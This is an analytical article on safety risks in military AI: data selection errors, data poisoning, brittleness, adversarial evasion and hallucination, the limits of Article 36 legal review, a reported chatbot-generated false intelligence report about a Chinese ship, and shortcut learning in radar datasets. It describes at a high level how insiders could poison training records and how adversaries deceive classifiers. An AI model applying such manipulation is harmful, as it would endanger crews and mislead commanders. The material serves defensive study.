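# Brittleness, poisoned data and poor data selection in military AI: safety risks that legal review can miss

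## How military AI systems learn from data, and three ways the data can fail them

Military artificial intelligence is software that armed forces use to recognise, predict, recommend or write things, and that learns most of its behaviour from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. Much of it does work such as forecasting when an engine will need repair, estimating how long a supplier will take to deliver a part, summarising documents and searching drone video for vehicles. Public debate, however, has mostly been about weapons that choose their own targets. Many of these programs are decision-support systems, which inform or recommend a decision that a person then makes.

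A program of this kind can still do harm. If it passes a cracked gear as sound, a helicopter may crash, and if it misjudges a delivery date, a unit may run out of spare parts. Some of the danger comes from the data. Developers may choose it badly, an enemy may corrupt it, or the finished system may work only in conditions close to those it learned from. States review the legality of new weapons under Article 36 of a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions, but that review often does not cover such systems, so somebody else has to look for these faults.

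### What the systems do

Maintenance is the best documented case. *Military Readiness* (2022), by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits US federal agencies for Congress, uses a tyre to explain predictive maintenance. A fixed schedule might replace the tyre every 30,000 miles or three years, whatever its condition. A predictive system combines sensor readings with past records to estimate when the tyre will wear out. GAO notes that this does not always require AI, but the maintenance company StandardAero uses machine learning to produce forecasts for five types of US Air Force engine, according to Airforce Technology's *StandardAero wins USAF predictive maintenance deal for F100-220 engines*. Janeway (2026), in *AMCOM commander highlights sustainment, innovation at Army aviation summit*, reports that the Army command that sustains helicopters and missiles has AI tools for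 oil analysis, back orders and inventory.

The Defense Logistics Agency (DLA) supplies the US armed forces with most of their consumable items, from clothing to repair parts. *AI to boost efficiency, optimize logistics support* (Reece, 2025) counted more than 55 AI models in production, testing or use at the agency, including one that identifies vendors who might sell counterfeit parts. Another model used ten years of purchasing history to predict how long vendors take to deliver. Planners use such estimates to decide how much stock to hold. *Transforming defense logistics planning* (Bella, 2026) reports that in March 2025 the agency's planners changed 165,000 delivery estimates based on the model's predictions, except where colleagues did not trust the result.

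The Pentagon gives its staff access to commercial large language models for paperwork through a platform called GenAI.mil. These models learn to write and summarise from vast amounts of text. A senior defence official said more than 2 million people used the platform in a single week (Graham, 2026, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*). ExecutiveGov's *War Department Adds OpenAI, Starshield AI Tools to GenAI.mil* reports 1.7 million unique users over the first nine months, so either use jumped or the two counts measure different things. The department intends the platform's version of ChatGPT for planning, policy, logistics and administration. The platform can reportedly also analyse drone footage (BGR, *The US Military Started Using An AI Chatbot*).

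An unarmed aircraft can do this kind of surveillance. *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (Persi Paoli, Afina and colleagues, 2025), a survey for the United Nations' disarmament research institute, describes software that searches satellite images, sensor data and intercepted communications for patterns or threats. It also lists recruitment and talent-management analytics among military uses of AI, but it names no such system in service, so the evidence for personnel screening is thinner than for the other uses.

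### How a model learns, and what a test score covers

A model is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training sets those numbers. The example used here to show how is a hypothetical model that screens helicopter gearboxes for developing faults, and all its figures are invented.

The developers of this invented model start with old maintenance records. Each record holds measurements (vibration, oil temperature, the amount of metal in the oil) and a label for what mechanics found when they opened the gearbox. The developers set aside a fifth of the records and train the model on the rest. For each training record, the model computes a score between 0 and 1. A formula measures how far the score is from the right answer, which is 1 for a faulty gearbox and 0 for a healthy one. An algorithm then adjusts every parameter slightly to reduce the error, and the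 process repeats many thousands of times. Finally, the developers pick a threshold, and the model flags any gearbox that scores above it.

The model learns from past records, not from a programmed rule, that metal in the oil is a bad sign. If faulty gearboxes tend to have more metal in their oil, training increases the weight on that measurement. Training does the same for anything else that happens to accompany faults in the records, including coincidences such as one depot's habit of rounding its temperatures. DLA's delivery model instead combines the answers of many decision trees, but its predictions also come only from past records.

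Fine-tuning is further training of a model that has already been trained. Developers first train a language model on an enormous body of general text, then on a much smaller set of examples that show the behaviour they want, such as good summaries of supply reports. This further training changes the model's parameters again, so the smaller set can also change its behaviour. Both sets are training data, as are any records that developers later use to update a system in service.

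The developers test the model on the fifth of the records they held back, comparing its flags with the labels and counting the errors. Because the model never trained on these records, memorising past cases will not help it, so the score is a fair estimate of how it will do on new records of the same kind.

A test estimates a model's error rate under the conditions that produced the test records. The estimate holds in actual use only if the model performs about as well there, and adding more records from the test conditions cannot establish that it does. Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions behind the training data and those met in use.

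Military testing habits make this easy to overlook. The US Department of Defense has long graded new technology on a nine-step scale of Technology Readiness Levels, designed mainly for hardware. Browne and Bailey (2025), in *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty*, point out that an AI model can reach level 7, a prototype shown in an operational environment, and still fail on inputs unlike its training data. Persi Paoli and colleagues give the example of a system that meets the standard for a desert but may not do as well in snow. Both arguments rest on how such models work, not on measurements of a fielded system, but their logic is hard to fault.

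### Three faults with different causes

Poor data selection is a developer's mistake in choosing which examples to collect, keep, label and weight for training and testing. Suppose the developers of the invented gearbox model use only records from depots that took the gearbox apart, because only those have reliable labels. Gearboxes that units scrapped in the field, often the worst ones, never enter the data, so the model will be weak on severe faults.

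Such mistakes are easy to make with real military records. An official says in Federal News Network's *Army's Project ARIA seeks to accelerate AI adoption across the force* (2026) that the US Army had to spend a lot of time cleaning up data from siloed, outdated systems that relied on manual entry before it could apply AI to its budget planning. DLA's problem is scarce data. Bella says 80% of the agency's five million items average zero orders a year, which leaves a forecasting model almost nothing to learn from.

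In data poisoning, an adversary deliberately adds, alters or relabels examples so that the model will behave differently later. In the invented case, a person with access to the maintenance database marks faulty gearboxes from one production batch as healthy, and the model learns to pass that batch. If some of the altered records land in the test set, those passes will count as correct. Systems that do routine work can also be attacked. Persi Paoli and colleagues argue that support functions contribute so much to a force's ability to mobilise that adversaries threaten them in the same way as targets nearer the front.

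Brittleness is a trained system's tendency to perform much worse when inputs differ from the training data. It can stay hidden for years if conditions hold steady. Suppose the invented model learned entirely from desert flights and its squadron then moves to the Arctic. Cold oil is thicker, the gearbox vibrates differently, and the model may start to flag healthy gearboxes or pass faulty ones. The move is the distribution shift, and brittleness is how badly performance drops because of it. Two models can go through the same move with only one of them becoming useless.

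In practice, poor data selection makes both brittleness and poisoning worse. The developers who gathered only desert records made their model more brittle than it had to be, and records from cold bases would have helped. Better selection can't remove all brittleness, though, because no archive contains data from a future war. Similarly, a developer who accepts every record in a contractor's database, with no provenance (the record of where data came from and who has changed it), will accept any poisoned records too.

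It can be hard to tell afterwards which fault occurred. A "healthy" label on a faulty gearbox looks the same in the database whether a tired mechanic or a saboteur entered it. The cause matters because the saboteur will try again after the developers correct the label. The remedies also differ. Developers need data from a wider range of climates to deal with cold oil, and strict control over who can edit the database to stop an insider.

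### Deceptive inputs and fabricated answers

An adversary can also leave the training data alone and deceive the finished model. A pattern painted on a truck might cause an image classifier to label the truck as something else. Persi Paoli and colleagues call this adversarial evasion. It differs from poisoning in that the attacker manipulates data the system captures in real time, rather than the data it trained on. In *Understanding Adversarial AI* (2025), an article for The Forge, a website of Australia's Department of Defence, Shaza Arif places evasion in the "testing phase". This phrase should be read broadly, as machine-learning writers often use "test time" to mean any moment after training, and evasion can occur in combat as well as in a developer's trials.

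Evasion resembles brittleness in that the attacker searches for inputs on which the model fails, and Browne and Bailey discuss both under robustness. But in evasion someone built the input to make the model fail, while a brittle model can fail without an enemy, for example when the weather changes.

Language models also hallucinate, meaning they produce plausible but false statements. This can happen even with clean, well-chosen data and an ordinary question, because training rewards likely sequences of words, which may not be true. Some US officials have raised this worry about GenAI.mil, BGR reports. One of the platform's tools checks its answers against stored Google search results to reduce the problem, but some service members fear that those results could introduce bad information. Someone who planted a falsehood on one of those web pages would mislead the model as it answered without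 changing its parameters, so this also differs from poisoning the training data.

### What the invented gearbox model catches and misses

Suppose the invented model goes into service and screens 10,000 gearbox records a year. In 100 of them the gearbox has a developing fault, so the base rate of faults is 1%. The model flags 90 of those 100, a detection rate of 90%. It also flags 495 of the 9,900 healthy gearboxes, a false-alarm rate of 5%.

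| Invented example, one year | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developing fault | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Healthy | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| All gearboxes | 585 | 9,415 | 10,000 |

Mechanics therefore open 585 gearboxes and find something wrong in 90, about 15%. People who hear "90% detection" tend to expect that a flag is right nine times in ten. The detection rate answers a different question, namely how many of the faulty gearboxes the model flags. To learn how many of the flagged gearboxes are faulty, one needs all three rates. With d for the detection rate, f for the false-alarm rate and b for the base rate, the share is

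d × b ÷ (d × b + f × (1 − b)) = 0.009 ÷ (0.009 + 0.0495) ≈ 0.15.

The figure is low because faults are rare. Healthy gearboxes outnumber faulty ones by 99 to 1, so a small percentage of the healthy group is far more gearboxes than a large percentage of the faulty group. If 10% of the gearboxes were faulty, the model with the same two error rates would flag 900 faulty gearboxes and 450 healthy ones, and two-thirds of its flags would be correct.

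Overall accuracy, the share of all records that the model classifies correctly, is even less informative. The invented model gets 9,495 of 10,000 right, about 95%. A program that never flagged anything would score 99% and find no faults. A single accuracy figure in a press report can therefore mislead. A Greek news article, Gazzetta's *Οι Αμερικανοί πεζοναύτες επιστρατεύουν την AI*, reports at second hand that a US Marine Corps general named almost 90% accuracy as a benchmark for useful fault prediction. The article does not define accuracy, and it adds that the figure is not a confirmed result for the system the Marine Corps is developing with a contractor.

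The invented model is still useful. It lets mechanics find 90 of the 100 faults by opening 585 gearboxes, whereas finding all 100 without it would mean opening all 10,000. GAO describes a real case in which sensors on an Apache attack helicopter detected a malfunction in a nose gearbox that might have failed within hours. An Army commander said the warning may have saved two lives. GAO does not say whether a trained model was involved.

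One such success is not enough to calculate a detection rate, and the armed services have been slow to collect the data they would need to do so. In 2022 GAO recommended that they set measurable goals for predictive maintenance, and its tracking still listed that recommendation as open for the Army and the Air Force in January 2026. The Navy did adopt measures, such as unscheduled maintenance hours per flight hour, but these track the upkeep of a fleet and don't show how many faults a model catches.

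In the invented example, the model passed 9,415 gearboxes, of which ten, or roughly one in 940, had faults it missed. A mechanic cannot tell from the model's output which ten they are. If the unit has dropped its scheduled inspections because it trusts the model, those ten gearboxes will fly again.

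## Why a system of little legal concern can still be unsafe

An air force that bought the hypothetical gearbox model would probably not submit it for legal review. If it did, the lawyers would have little to object to, because the law of war does not prohibit errors in assessing gearboxes. The ten faulty gearboxes that the model passes each year would be just as dangerous after the review.

### What reviewers ask under Article 36

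Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". Buchan (2026) explains in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review* that the state may not field the weapon if every use would be unlawful, and that reviewers attach conditions if only some uses would be. For example, they might approve an autonomous incendiary weapon for use against structures and empty vehicles but not against people.

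Reviewers must consider all the international law that binds their state, including human rights law and environmental law. The largest part is international humanitarian law (IHL), which governs the conduct of armed conflict. Its rule of distinction requires attackers to aim at military objectives, not civilians. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage, and the rule on precautions requires commanders to do what is feasible to reduce that harm. Reviewers judge the weapon in its normal or expected use and need not consider every possible misuse.

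The treaty lets each state decide who carries out reviews. Some states have standing committees, but a single defence official can also conduct a review, as can a commander in the field with a legal adviser. Buchan doubts that a commander could review complicated AI. Reviewers need legal expertise and don't have to be engineers, but they must understand a system's training and test results well enough to judge its legality. In practice, they have to ask technical experts, who may work for the company selling the system.

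More than 170 states have joined the protocol, but fewer than 20 countries are known to review new weapons, even missiles. Buchan takes the second figure from a 2019 article, and states tend to keep their reviews secret, so the true number may be higher. The United States and Israel have not joined the protocol but still carry out reviews, and the United States describes its reviews as policy rather than a legal duty.

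### Which systems reviewers leave out

The protocol does not define "weapon" or "means of warfare", so lawyers disagree about the boundary. They widely accept that a weapon is an instrument for conducting attacks, which IHL defines as acts of violence against an adversary. Buchan also counts sensors and software that are integral to the weapon, such as a missile's targeting sensor. A means of warfare is equipment that is not a weapon but directly affects a force's ability to attack.

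On this reading, some decision-support systems need a legal review even though people make the final decision. Buchan includes Lavender, an Israeli program that marks people as suspected members of armed groups, and Gospel, which does the same for buildings and other structures. Both supply information for choosing targets. He excludes software that maps terrain or helps aircraft and ships to navigate. But an aircraft could crash into a hillside if its navigation program gets its position wrong by a mile.

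Netta Goussac and Rain Liivoja, two specialists in weapons law writing in the Lieber Institute's *CyCon 2025 Series* (2025), point out that unarmed vessels and vehicles built for surveillance do not fit neatly into the categories that states review. Under Buchan's test, an unmanned boat would need a review if it tracked enemy ships for a missile battery, but not if it charted the sea floor.

The use of a system can also change after lawyers have classified it. Assaad and Dorsey (2025), in *Designing Lawful Military AI*, give the example of Project Maven, a US program that began as a tool for analysing video and became a targeting tool after its operators experimented with it. Buchan thinks a significant change like this should trigger a new review, but somebody first has to notice that the operators are using the system in a new way.

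American practice is narrower than Buchan's reading of the treaty, because the United States reviews weapons and weapon systems but not means and methods of warfare more generally. A 1979 Army regulation that Buchan quotes counts a component as part of a weapon system only if it directly injures people or damages property. Under that wording, a program that only lists targets could escape review. The Pentagon's separate policy on autonomy, Directive 3000.09, appears to have the same limit, since its title is *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* and neither a maintenance model nor a chatbot that drafts reports is a weapon system in the ordinary sense.

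It is harder to decide whether commercial software needs a legal review. In *Legal Reviews of War Algorithms* (Lieber Institute, 2025), Tobias Vestner and Nicolò Borgesano suggest that lawyers could draw on their experience with cyber weapons. States do not include cyber tools in weapons reviews if they intend to use them only below the threshold of armed conflict, but civilian software should get a review when a military acquires it for use in conflict. If the Pentagon bought a language model for paperwork and analysts then used it during a war, lawyers could argue either way about whether it needed a review.

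### The argument that lawful does not mean safe

The case for checking safety separately from legality has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Legal reviewers ask whether using a system would break international law.
2. A system whose use is lawful can still be unreliable.
3. An unreliable system can kill its own side's crews, waste forces or start a crisis.
4. Legal clearance therefore does not show that a system is safe.

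Buchan writes that Article 36 does not require a technical review of how efficient a weapon is, or any ethical, policy or economic review. A state may choose to add any of these.

Legal review is least useful for judging a system's reliability when few legal rules bear on its task. The invented gearbox model misses 10 of every 100 faults. If it missed 50, many more helicopters would fly with failing gearboxes, but flying them would still not be an attack, and the rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions would apply no differently. Lawyers would reach the same conclusion about both versions of the model, so a commander could not use it to determine which version he has.

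A lawyer might argue that Article 36 also covers human rights law, and that a state owes its own aircrew some protection of their lives. That could support a legal objection, at least to a very bad model. But the human rights problems Buchan discusses concern surveillance and privacy, and a review focused on those would not find a missed gear fault.

For systems closer to combat, the gap between legal concern and safety risk is smaller, but it remains. Assaad and Dorsey argue that Lavender and Gospel could in principle satisfy the formal criteria of an Article 36 review, despite reports that their technical inaccuracy contributed to civilian harm in Gaza. They blame the harm mostly on how the Israeli military used the systems, particularly how quickly the systems generated targets and how many. No review of either system is public, so the argument about Article 36 is a judgement about what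 a review could have concluded.

The same two authors also come close to denying that a lawful system can be unreliable. They propose building legal requirements into every stage of a system's life, and they expect the result to be lawful and "thereby" reliable. But their proposal also includes engineering tests, and it is these tests that would make the system more reliable. They themselves complain that developers have often sidelined such testing to deploy faster, which would matter much less if complying with the law guaranteed reliability.

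The claim that these systems can cause harm rests mainly on what they do, not on a record of accidents. A system that judged a failing gearbox to be sound, like the gearbox on the Apache GAO described, could kill both crew members. A consistent error in the Defense Logistics Agency's delivery model could leave many units short of parts at once. Neither case is evidence that a faulty model has killed anyone, but they do show that armed forces rely on software for decisions where a mistake could be fatal.

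Legal review is still useful, and a system that hasn't been reviewed is not necessarily unsafe. Goussac and Liivoja describe legal advice as one input among several, alongside technical, operational and ethical advice. They think a finding that the normal use of a system is unlawful should override any advice in favour of it. A finding that its use is lawful should not be read as a recommendation, because it only leaves the decision-maker free to weigh the other advice.

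### Whether faulty data is already a legal problem

Some lawyers would say that the argument separates law and safety too sharply. A reviewer has to foresee what a weapon will do to decide whether an attack with it would be lawful, and that is impossible if the weapon's behaviour is unreliable. Bad data would then be a legal problem as well as a technical one.

Buchan lists incomplete, limited, synthetic and biased training data among the difficulties for reviewers, because a system trained on such data may behave unpredictably in a new environment. He also warns about systems whose developers cannot explain how they work. Such a system might distinguish soldiers from civilians very well in tests, but without an explanation, its success may be luck. He makes technical experts responsible for satisfying reviewers that a system is explainable, predictable and secure. If they fail, reviewers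 may restrict the system to defensive use or to stable environments, require direct human control, or refuse to approve it.

One of his examples describes something close to brittleness. He imagines an unmanned vehicle that carries a machine gun and selects its own targets. In tests it tells soldiers from civilians accurately at low speed, on stable ground and in good weather, but much less accurately at high speed, on rough ground and in bad weather. The reviewer gives commanders a checklist so that they use the vehicle only where it can comply with the rule of distinction. An engineer worried about distribution shift would want much the same restriction.

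Buchan is not unusual in treating these faults as problems for the state that uses the system. Kwik (2024) writes in *Is wearing these sunglasses an attack?* that legal writers sometimes mention brittleness and AI's dependence on data, usually as matters that a system's owner should account for.

The functional approach extends this idea. Traditional reviewers first ask whether a system is a weapon, means or method of warfare. If it is, they look for a specific prohibition, then check the general bans on weapons that cause unnecessary suffering or have indiscriminate effects, and may then apply national policy. Colonel Damian Copeland of the Australian Defence Force, in the Lieber Institute's *AWS Legal Review Series* (2024), proposes that reviews of autonomous weapons include an extra step to examine what the software does.

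A reviewer taking that step would first choose a function, such as identifying a target, and find the IHL rules that govern it. The reviewer would then determine the standard of compliance those rules require and where the force intends to use the weapon. Next, the reviewer would consider technical and performance data for the function, along with tests in realistic scenarios with varied terrain, weather and tactical situations. The reviewer would use this evidence to assess the legal risk, decide how much human control the function needs, and confirm who is responsible for it. The reviewer would also record any problem of reliability, predictability or explainability that raises legal risk. When Copeland wrote in March 2024, Australia planned to try this process over the following one to two years.

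His version covers only functions that the rules on targeting regulate. Goussac and Liivoja would extend it to military AI in general by asking whether international law regulates a system's functions in any way. This would cover many systems that are not weapons. For example, it would cover a program that helps decide which ships to stop, whatever the program is called, because the law of the sea governs when ships can be stopped.

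The invented gearbox model shows a limit of even this broader version. The model estimates whether a gearbox has a developing fault, and no rule on the conduct of hostilities regulates that estimate. A functional reviewer would therefore stop at the first step, before asking for any performance data. Where the law does regulate a function, the reviewer will consider reliability only as far as it creates legal risk. A targeting program that sends half its user's missiles into empty desert might raise no concern about civilians, but the force using it could lose the battle.

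The objection therefore holds for targeting systems and others whose mistakes would break a legal rule. A thorough reviewer of such a system will ask for much of the evidence a safety engineer wants. But the objection fails for maintenance, supply and most administrative work, where armed forces already use a great deal of AI.

### The Chinese ship

In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated in the US military saying that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons program. The claim was false and had come from a chatbot. Lillis and Cohen (2026) first reported the story for CNN on 18 September, in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*.

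According to Hindustan Times' summary of CNN's account, an analyst at a special operations command asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot combined public information with secret intercepted signals and misidentified the material on board. The analyst then used AI again to format the findings as a standard intelligence report, and sent it out. Commanders planned to intercept the ship. Armed personnel were preparing to board and military aircraft were already in the air when officials looked at the intelligence more closely, found the mistake and called off the operation.

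CNN's account rests on four anonymous sources. Neither the Pentagon nor the Pacific command where the intelligence originated commented, and US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, did not immediately respond to AFP (*Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship*, 2026). Many outlets repeated CNN's story, but their articles add no evidence. One source said the report "almost started a war", which is hard to assess because nobody can say how China would have reacted. The Maritime Executive, in *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*, expected a boarding to cause a serious diplomatic incident and called the aborted operation a misuse of resources. That more modest description still supports the claim that an unreliable tool can waste forces and push two countries towards a crisis.

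Nothing published so far shows that poor data selection, poisoning or brittleness caused the error. TechRadar notes in *A chatbot wrongly identified a Chinese ship's cargo as nuclear materials* that the public does not know what material the chatbot misidentified. CNN could not establish whether the chatbot was a commercial or a government product. The chatbot may have hallucinated, and an ambiguous manifest or a leading question could have contributed.

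A second allegation, which concerns data more directly, is that an AI targeting platform relied on outdated geographical data in an American strike on Minab, in Iran. Three US senators asked for inspectors general to investigate both this strike and the ship case. Gulf News, in *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures*, notes that the material the senators released does not independently establish either failure. Even if the Minab reports are right, outdated maps in a system already in use are a different problem from bad training data. A targeting platform is also the sort of system Buchan would send for legal review, so Minab is a weaker example of a danger that lawyers never see.

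The ship case also raises legal questions, including whether American troops may board a Chinese ship. Goussac and Liivoja name the law of the sea and the law on the use of force among the rules that can apply to military AI. If troops had boarded the ship because of the false report, the operation might have been unlawful, but that would have been a judgement on the operation, not on the chatbot. A lawyer who reviewed the chatbot beforehand would have looked at its normal or expected use. If that was to answer questions and draft documents, it was lawful, and the lawyer could have approved the chatbot without learning how often it makes up facts such as a ship's cargo.

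### How much a human check catches

The strongest reply to worries about decision-support systems is that they only advise, and a person who knows the subject can reject bad advice. The officials who rechecked the intelligence caught the mistake and rejected the advice before any action at sea.

They caught the error very late, however, after several people had missed it. The analyst had two chances to notice it, when the chatbot answered and when the AI formatted the report. It isn't publicly known what checks anyone applied before the report reached the people preparing the operation. The formatting probably made the error harder to notice, because the report looked like any other and its readers had no obvious reason to suspect that a chatbot had supplied the central claim.

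Having several people read a report protects less than it appears to when they all read the same document. Suppose three people read every report and each catches 80% of the false ones (these figures are invented). If they miss errors independently, a false report gets past all three 0.8% of the time (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). If all three rely on the same polished summary and overlook the same errors, the second and third readers add nothing and 20% of false reports get through. Real readers fall somewhere between these extremes. In the ship case, the error came to light when officials went back to the underlying information and could check the summary against it.

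Working conditions also affect how well people check AI output. Some intelligence officials told CNN that AI was increasing the pressure on analysts to produce reports faster, according to The Indian Express's *How an AI chatbot's false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war*. Several of CNN's sources thought younger analysts were more likely to trust the tools without enough scrutiny, according to Outlook India's *How A False AI Nuclear Report 'Almost Started A War'*. One said there was "no real guidance" on how a human in the loop would prevent civilian casualties or attacks on friendly troops. These are impressions from unnamed sources, not measurements of how well analysts check their tools. Assaad and Dorsey similarly worry that faster targeting software may encourage people to rely on unverified results.

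One success is also weak evidence of how often checking works. A false report that officials catch with aircraft in the air is newsworthy, but one that nobody catches may never be recognized as false. One of CNN's sources said that similar fabrications had turned up elsewhere in the intelligence community, but gave no count.

For some systems, the human check catches only one of the two kinds of error. Mechanics open the gearboxes that the hypothetical model flags, so they discover its false alarms. However careful they are, they will not find the ten faults it missed, because nobody gives them those gearboxes to inspect. The squadron could have them open every gearbox that the model passes, but then it would have no use for the model. It could instead open a random sample, but with about one missed fault in every 940 passed gearboxes, a sample of 100 would contain none of the ten about 90%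 of the time.

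## How poorly selected training data produces a faulty system

Some of the ten faults that the hypothetical gearbox model misses each year may leave no trace in the vibration and oil readings. The model could have caught others if its developers had trained it on better examples.

Developers collect, filter, label and weight data, then set some aside for testing. *Bytes and Battles* (2024), by Yasmin Afina and Sarah Grand-Clément for the Canadian think tank CIGI, lists more steps, from collection to deletion. A mistake at any step can produce a faulty model, and a mistake in the test data can also hide the fault.

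Much of the public evidence comes from radar. Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) builds images of the ground from radar echoes and works at night and in almost any weather. *Explainability of Deep SAR ATR Through Feature Analysis* (Belloni, Aouf and colleagues, 2021) points out that only trained specialists can interpret these images, so software that identifies the vehicles in them would save a lot of work.

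### Errors at each step of selection

The most basic error in data collection is leaving out conditions in which the system will operate. Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, measured the effect using ATRNet-STAR, a public set of radar images of 40 civilian vehicle types. The images were taken at four depression angles (how steeply the radar points down). Networks trained at one angle identified 83–89% of the vehicles in other images from that angle. Average accuracy was 57% when the nearest training angle was 15° from the test angle, 39% when it was 30° away and 26% when it was 45° away.

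Real image archives often cover most vehicles well and a few badly. Shaya simulated this by training a network on 30 vehicle types at both 15° and 60°, and on another ten at 15° only. At 60°, the network correctly identified the 30 types 69% of the time and the ten types 9% of the time. When none of the 40 types had training images at 60°, accuracy was 22%, so adding images of some vehicles made the network worse at recognising the rest. It labelled almost 90% of the images of the ten types as one of the 30. Apparently it had learned to associate the steep angle with the 30 types it had seen from that angle in training. The network could not answer "unknown", so an analyst would have received a definite wrong answer.

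When developers then filter the data, they can keep too much of it. If the maker of the invented gearbox changed its bearings five years ago, older records describe vibrations that current gearboxes no longer produce. Developers will be tempted to keep those records because they may contain most of the known faults. Radar researchers are also tempted to keep old data. *Towards a Large Language-Vision Question Answering Model for MSTAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2026) still relies on MSTAR, a set of radar images of military vehicles that US defence researchers produced in 1995 and 1996.

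Developers can also discard too much data. A program that deletes implausibly strong vibration readings as sensor errors may delete the readings from gearboxes that were about to break.

Labelling errors are especially damaging when a model is trained to detect something rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 gearbox records come from faulty gearboxes, and clerks label all 100 correctly but mislabel 1% of the healthy ones as faulty. About half of the gearboxes labelled faulty (99 of 199) are then healthy, even though 99% of all the labels are correct.

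*Collaborative Learning of Scattering and Deep Features for SAR Target Recognition* (2025) proposes a way to train radar networks when some of the labels are wrong. Such methods are unlikely to help if the labels consistently measure the wrong thing. Suppose the gearbox archive does not record what mechanics found inside, so the developers count a gearbox as faulty if the unit replaced it. Replacement is then a proxy, a measurable stand-in for the fault. But units also replace gearboxes on a schedule, or because a spare is available. The model will learn to predict replacements, and the test will not expose the mistake because its labels use the same proxy.

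Weighting determines how much each record influences the model. Without adjustment, the most common conditions have the most influence. Developers can repeat the few records they have from a rare condition, but this adds no new information and gives any errors in those records more influence too. When the total amount of data is fixed, adding variety can also lower accuracy. Shaya trained networks on 230 images of each vehicle type and tested them at 45°. A network trained only on images from 30° scored 71%. When half of the images came from 15° instead, the score dropped to 64%, because less relevant images had replaced more relevant ones. More data at every angle might change this result, but Shaya did not test that. At least with small archives, developers need to know where a system will operate before they can weight its data sensibly, and armed forces often cannot tell them.

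Finally, the developers set aside records for testing. The test score is fair only if these records are new to the model, and a random split may not ensure that. A helicopter that flies every day produces a long series of nearly identical gearbox readings. If the developers split these readings at random, the same gearbox appears in both the training and test data, and the model can score well by recognising individual gearboxes. The developers can prevent this by putting all the records from any one gearbox in the same set, either training or test.

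Shaya refuses to make new random splits for a similar reason, since radar images of one vehicle from neighbouring directions are almost duplicates. But the standard split that comes with ATRNet-STAR is random, so scores on it probably overstate how well a network would perform on vehicles that were not in its training data.

### How an average hides the desert

Even a test without overlap can mislead if it contains the same imbalance as the training data. Suppose that 95% of the invented gearbox records come from temperate bases and 5% from deserts, and that faults are equally common in both. The model catches 92% of the faults at temperate bases and 52% of those in deserts. A test set with 1,000 faulty gearboxes would give these results:

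| Invented test set | Faulty gearboxes | Caught | Missed | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperate bases | 950 | 874 | 76 | 92% |
| Desert bases | 50 | 26 | 24 | 52% |
| All bases | 1,000 | 900 | 100 | 90% |

The pooled detection rate is the average of the two rates, weighted by their shares of the faults:

0.95 × 92% + 0.05 × 52% = 87.4% + 2.6% = 90%.

The 90% figure is calculated correctly, but an officer who reads it will not know that the model misses nearly half the faults in deserts, which is what matters to a squadron about to move there.

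The pooled rate depends very little on the desert rate. If the model missed every desert fault, the pooled rate would still be 87.4%. Raising the desert rate from 52% to 72% would add one percentage point to the pooled rate, but so would raising the temperate rate from 92% to just over 93%. Developers who judge their work by the pooled rate therefore have little reason to spend months collecting desert records.

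Reporting the two rates separately would reveal the weakness, though not its exact size. With only 50 faulty desert gearboxes in the test, the true desert rate could plausibly lie between about 38% and 66%. Collecting even those 50 would take the developers ten years if the fleet has 100 faults a year and 5% of them occur in deserts.

### Shortcut learning and the MSTAR images

Shortcut learning occurs when a model relies on an incidental feature that accompanies the right answer in its training data. For example, if every training image of one type of tank shows it on wet grass, the model can learn to identify that tank by the grass instead of the turret.

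Something like this happened with MSTAR, a set of radar images of ten types of vehicle, including tanks, armoured personnel carriers, a truck and a bulldozer. In the standard test, developers train a network on images taken at a depression angle of 17° and test it on images taken at 15°. Recent networks get about 99% right. But *Learning Invariant Representation via Contrastive Feature Alignment* (2023) notes that the images of a given type often all have the same background. In *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2023) add that although the scenes were all flat grassland, the height, density and water content of the plants can change the background radar echoes, which specialists call clutter.

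Shaya tested how well a network could identify the vehicles in MSTAR images from the background clutter alone, by blanking out the middle of every image, where the vehicle is, and leaving only a frame 16 pixels wide. A network trained on 3,671 of these frames correctly identified the missing vehicle in 73.3% of 3,203 others, compared with 10% for guessing. A network given only the vehicle and its immediate surroundings scored 98.5%, and one given the whole image scored 99.1%. Either part of the image is therefore enough for a high score, but these results do not establish which part a network uses when given both.

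Belloni and colleagues trained a network on whole images and hid parts of the picture only during testing. Accuracy fell from 98% to 27% when they hid the vehicle, and to 33% when they hid the background clutter. The network relied on the clutter almost as heavily as on the vehicle. Results differed greatly between vehicles. The network recognised the BTR70, an armoured personnel carrier, 6% of the time from the vehicle alone and 70% of the time from the clutter alone. It recognised a ZSU air-defence vehicle 99% of the time from the vehicle alone.

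This method may exaggerate the dependence on clutter. The network had not been trained on images with blacked-out areas, so these could cause errors whatever they covered. The area around a vehicle may also contain echoes from the vehicle itself, which would be legitimate evidence of its shape.

Li and colleagues estimated how much the vehicle, shadow and clutter in an image each contributed to a network's decision. They replaced these regions with faint noise in every possible combination and calculated a Shapley value for each region, which is the average change in the network's score for the correct vehicle when that region is restored. Across eight networks, clutter accounted for between 27% and 50% of the total. The network with the 50% share also had the highest test accuracy, 98.2%, so a buyer who compared test scores would have chosen the network that depended most on clutter.

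*Feature Relevance Evaluation using Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP* (2022) is the one contrary result. It used heatmaps of influential pixels, among other methods, and concluded that clutter played no role in how its network classified MSTAR vehicles. That may be true of that network, since the eight networks that Li and colleagues examined also varied a good deal, but it does not show that networks trained on MSTAR generally ignore clutter.

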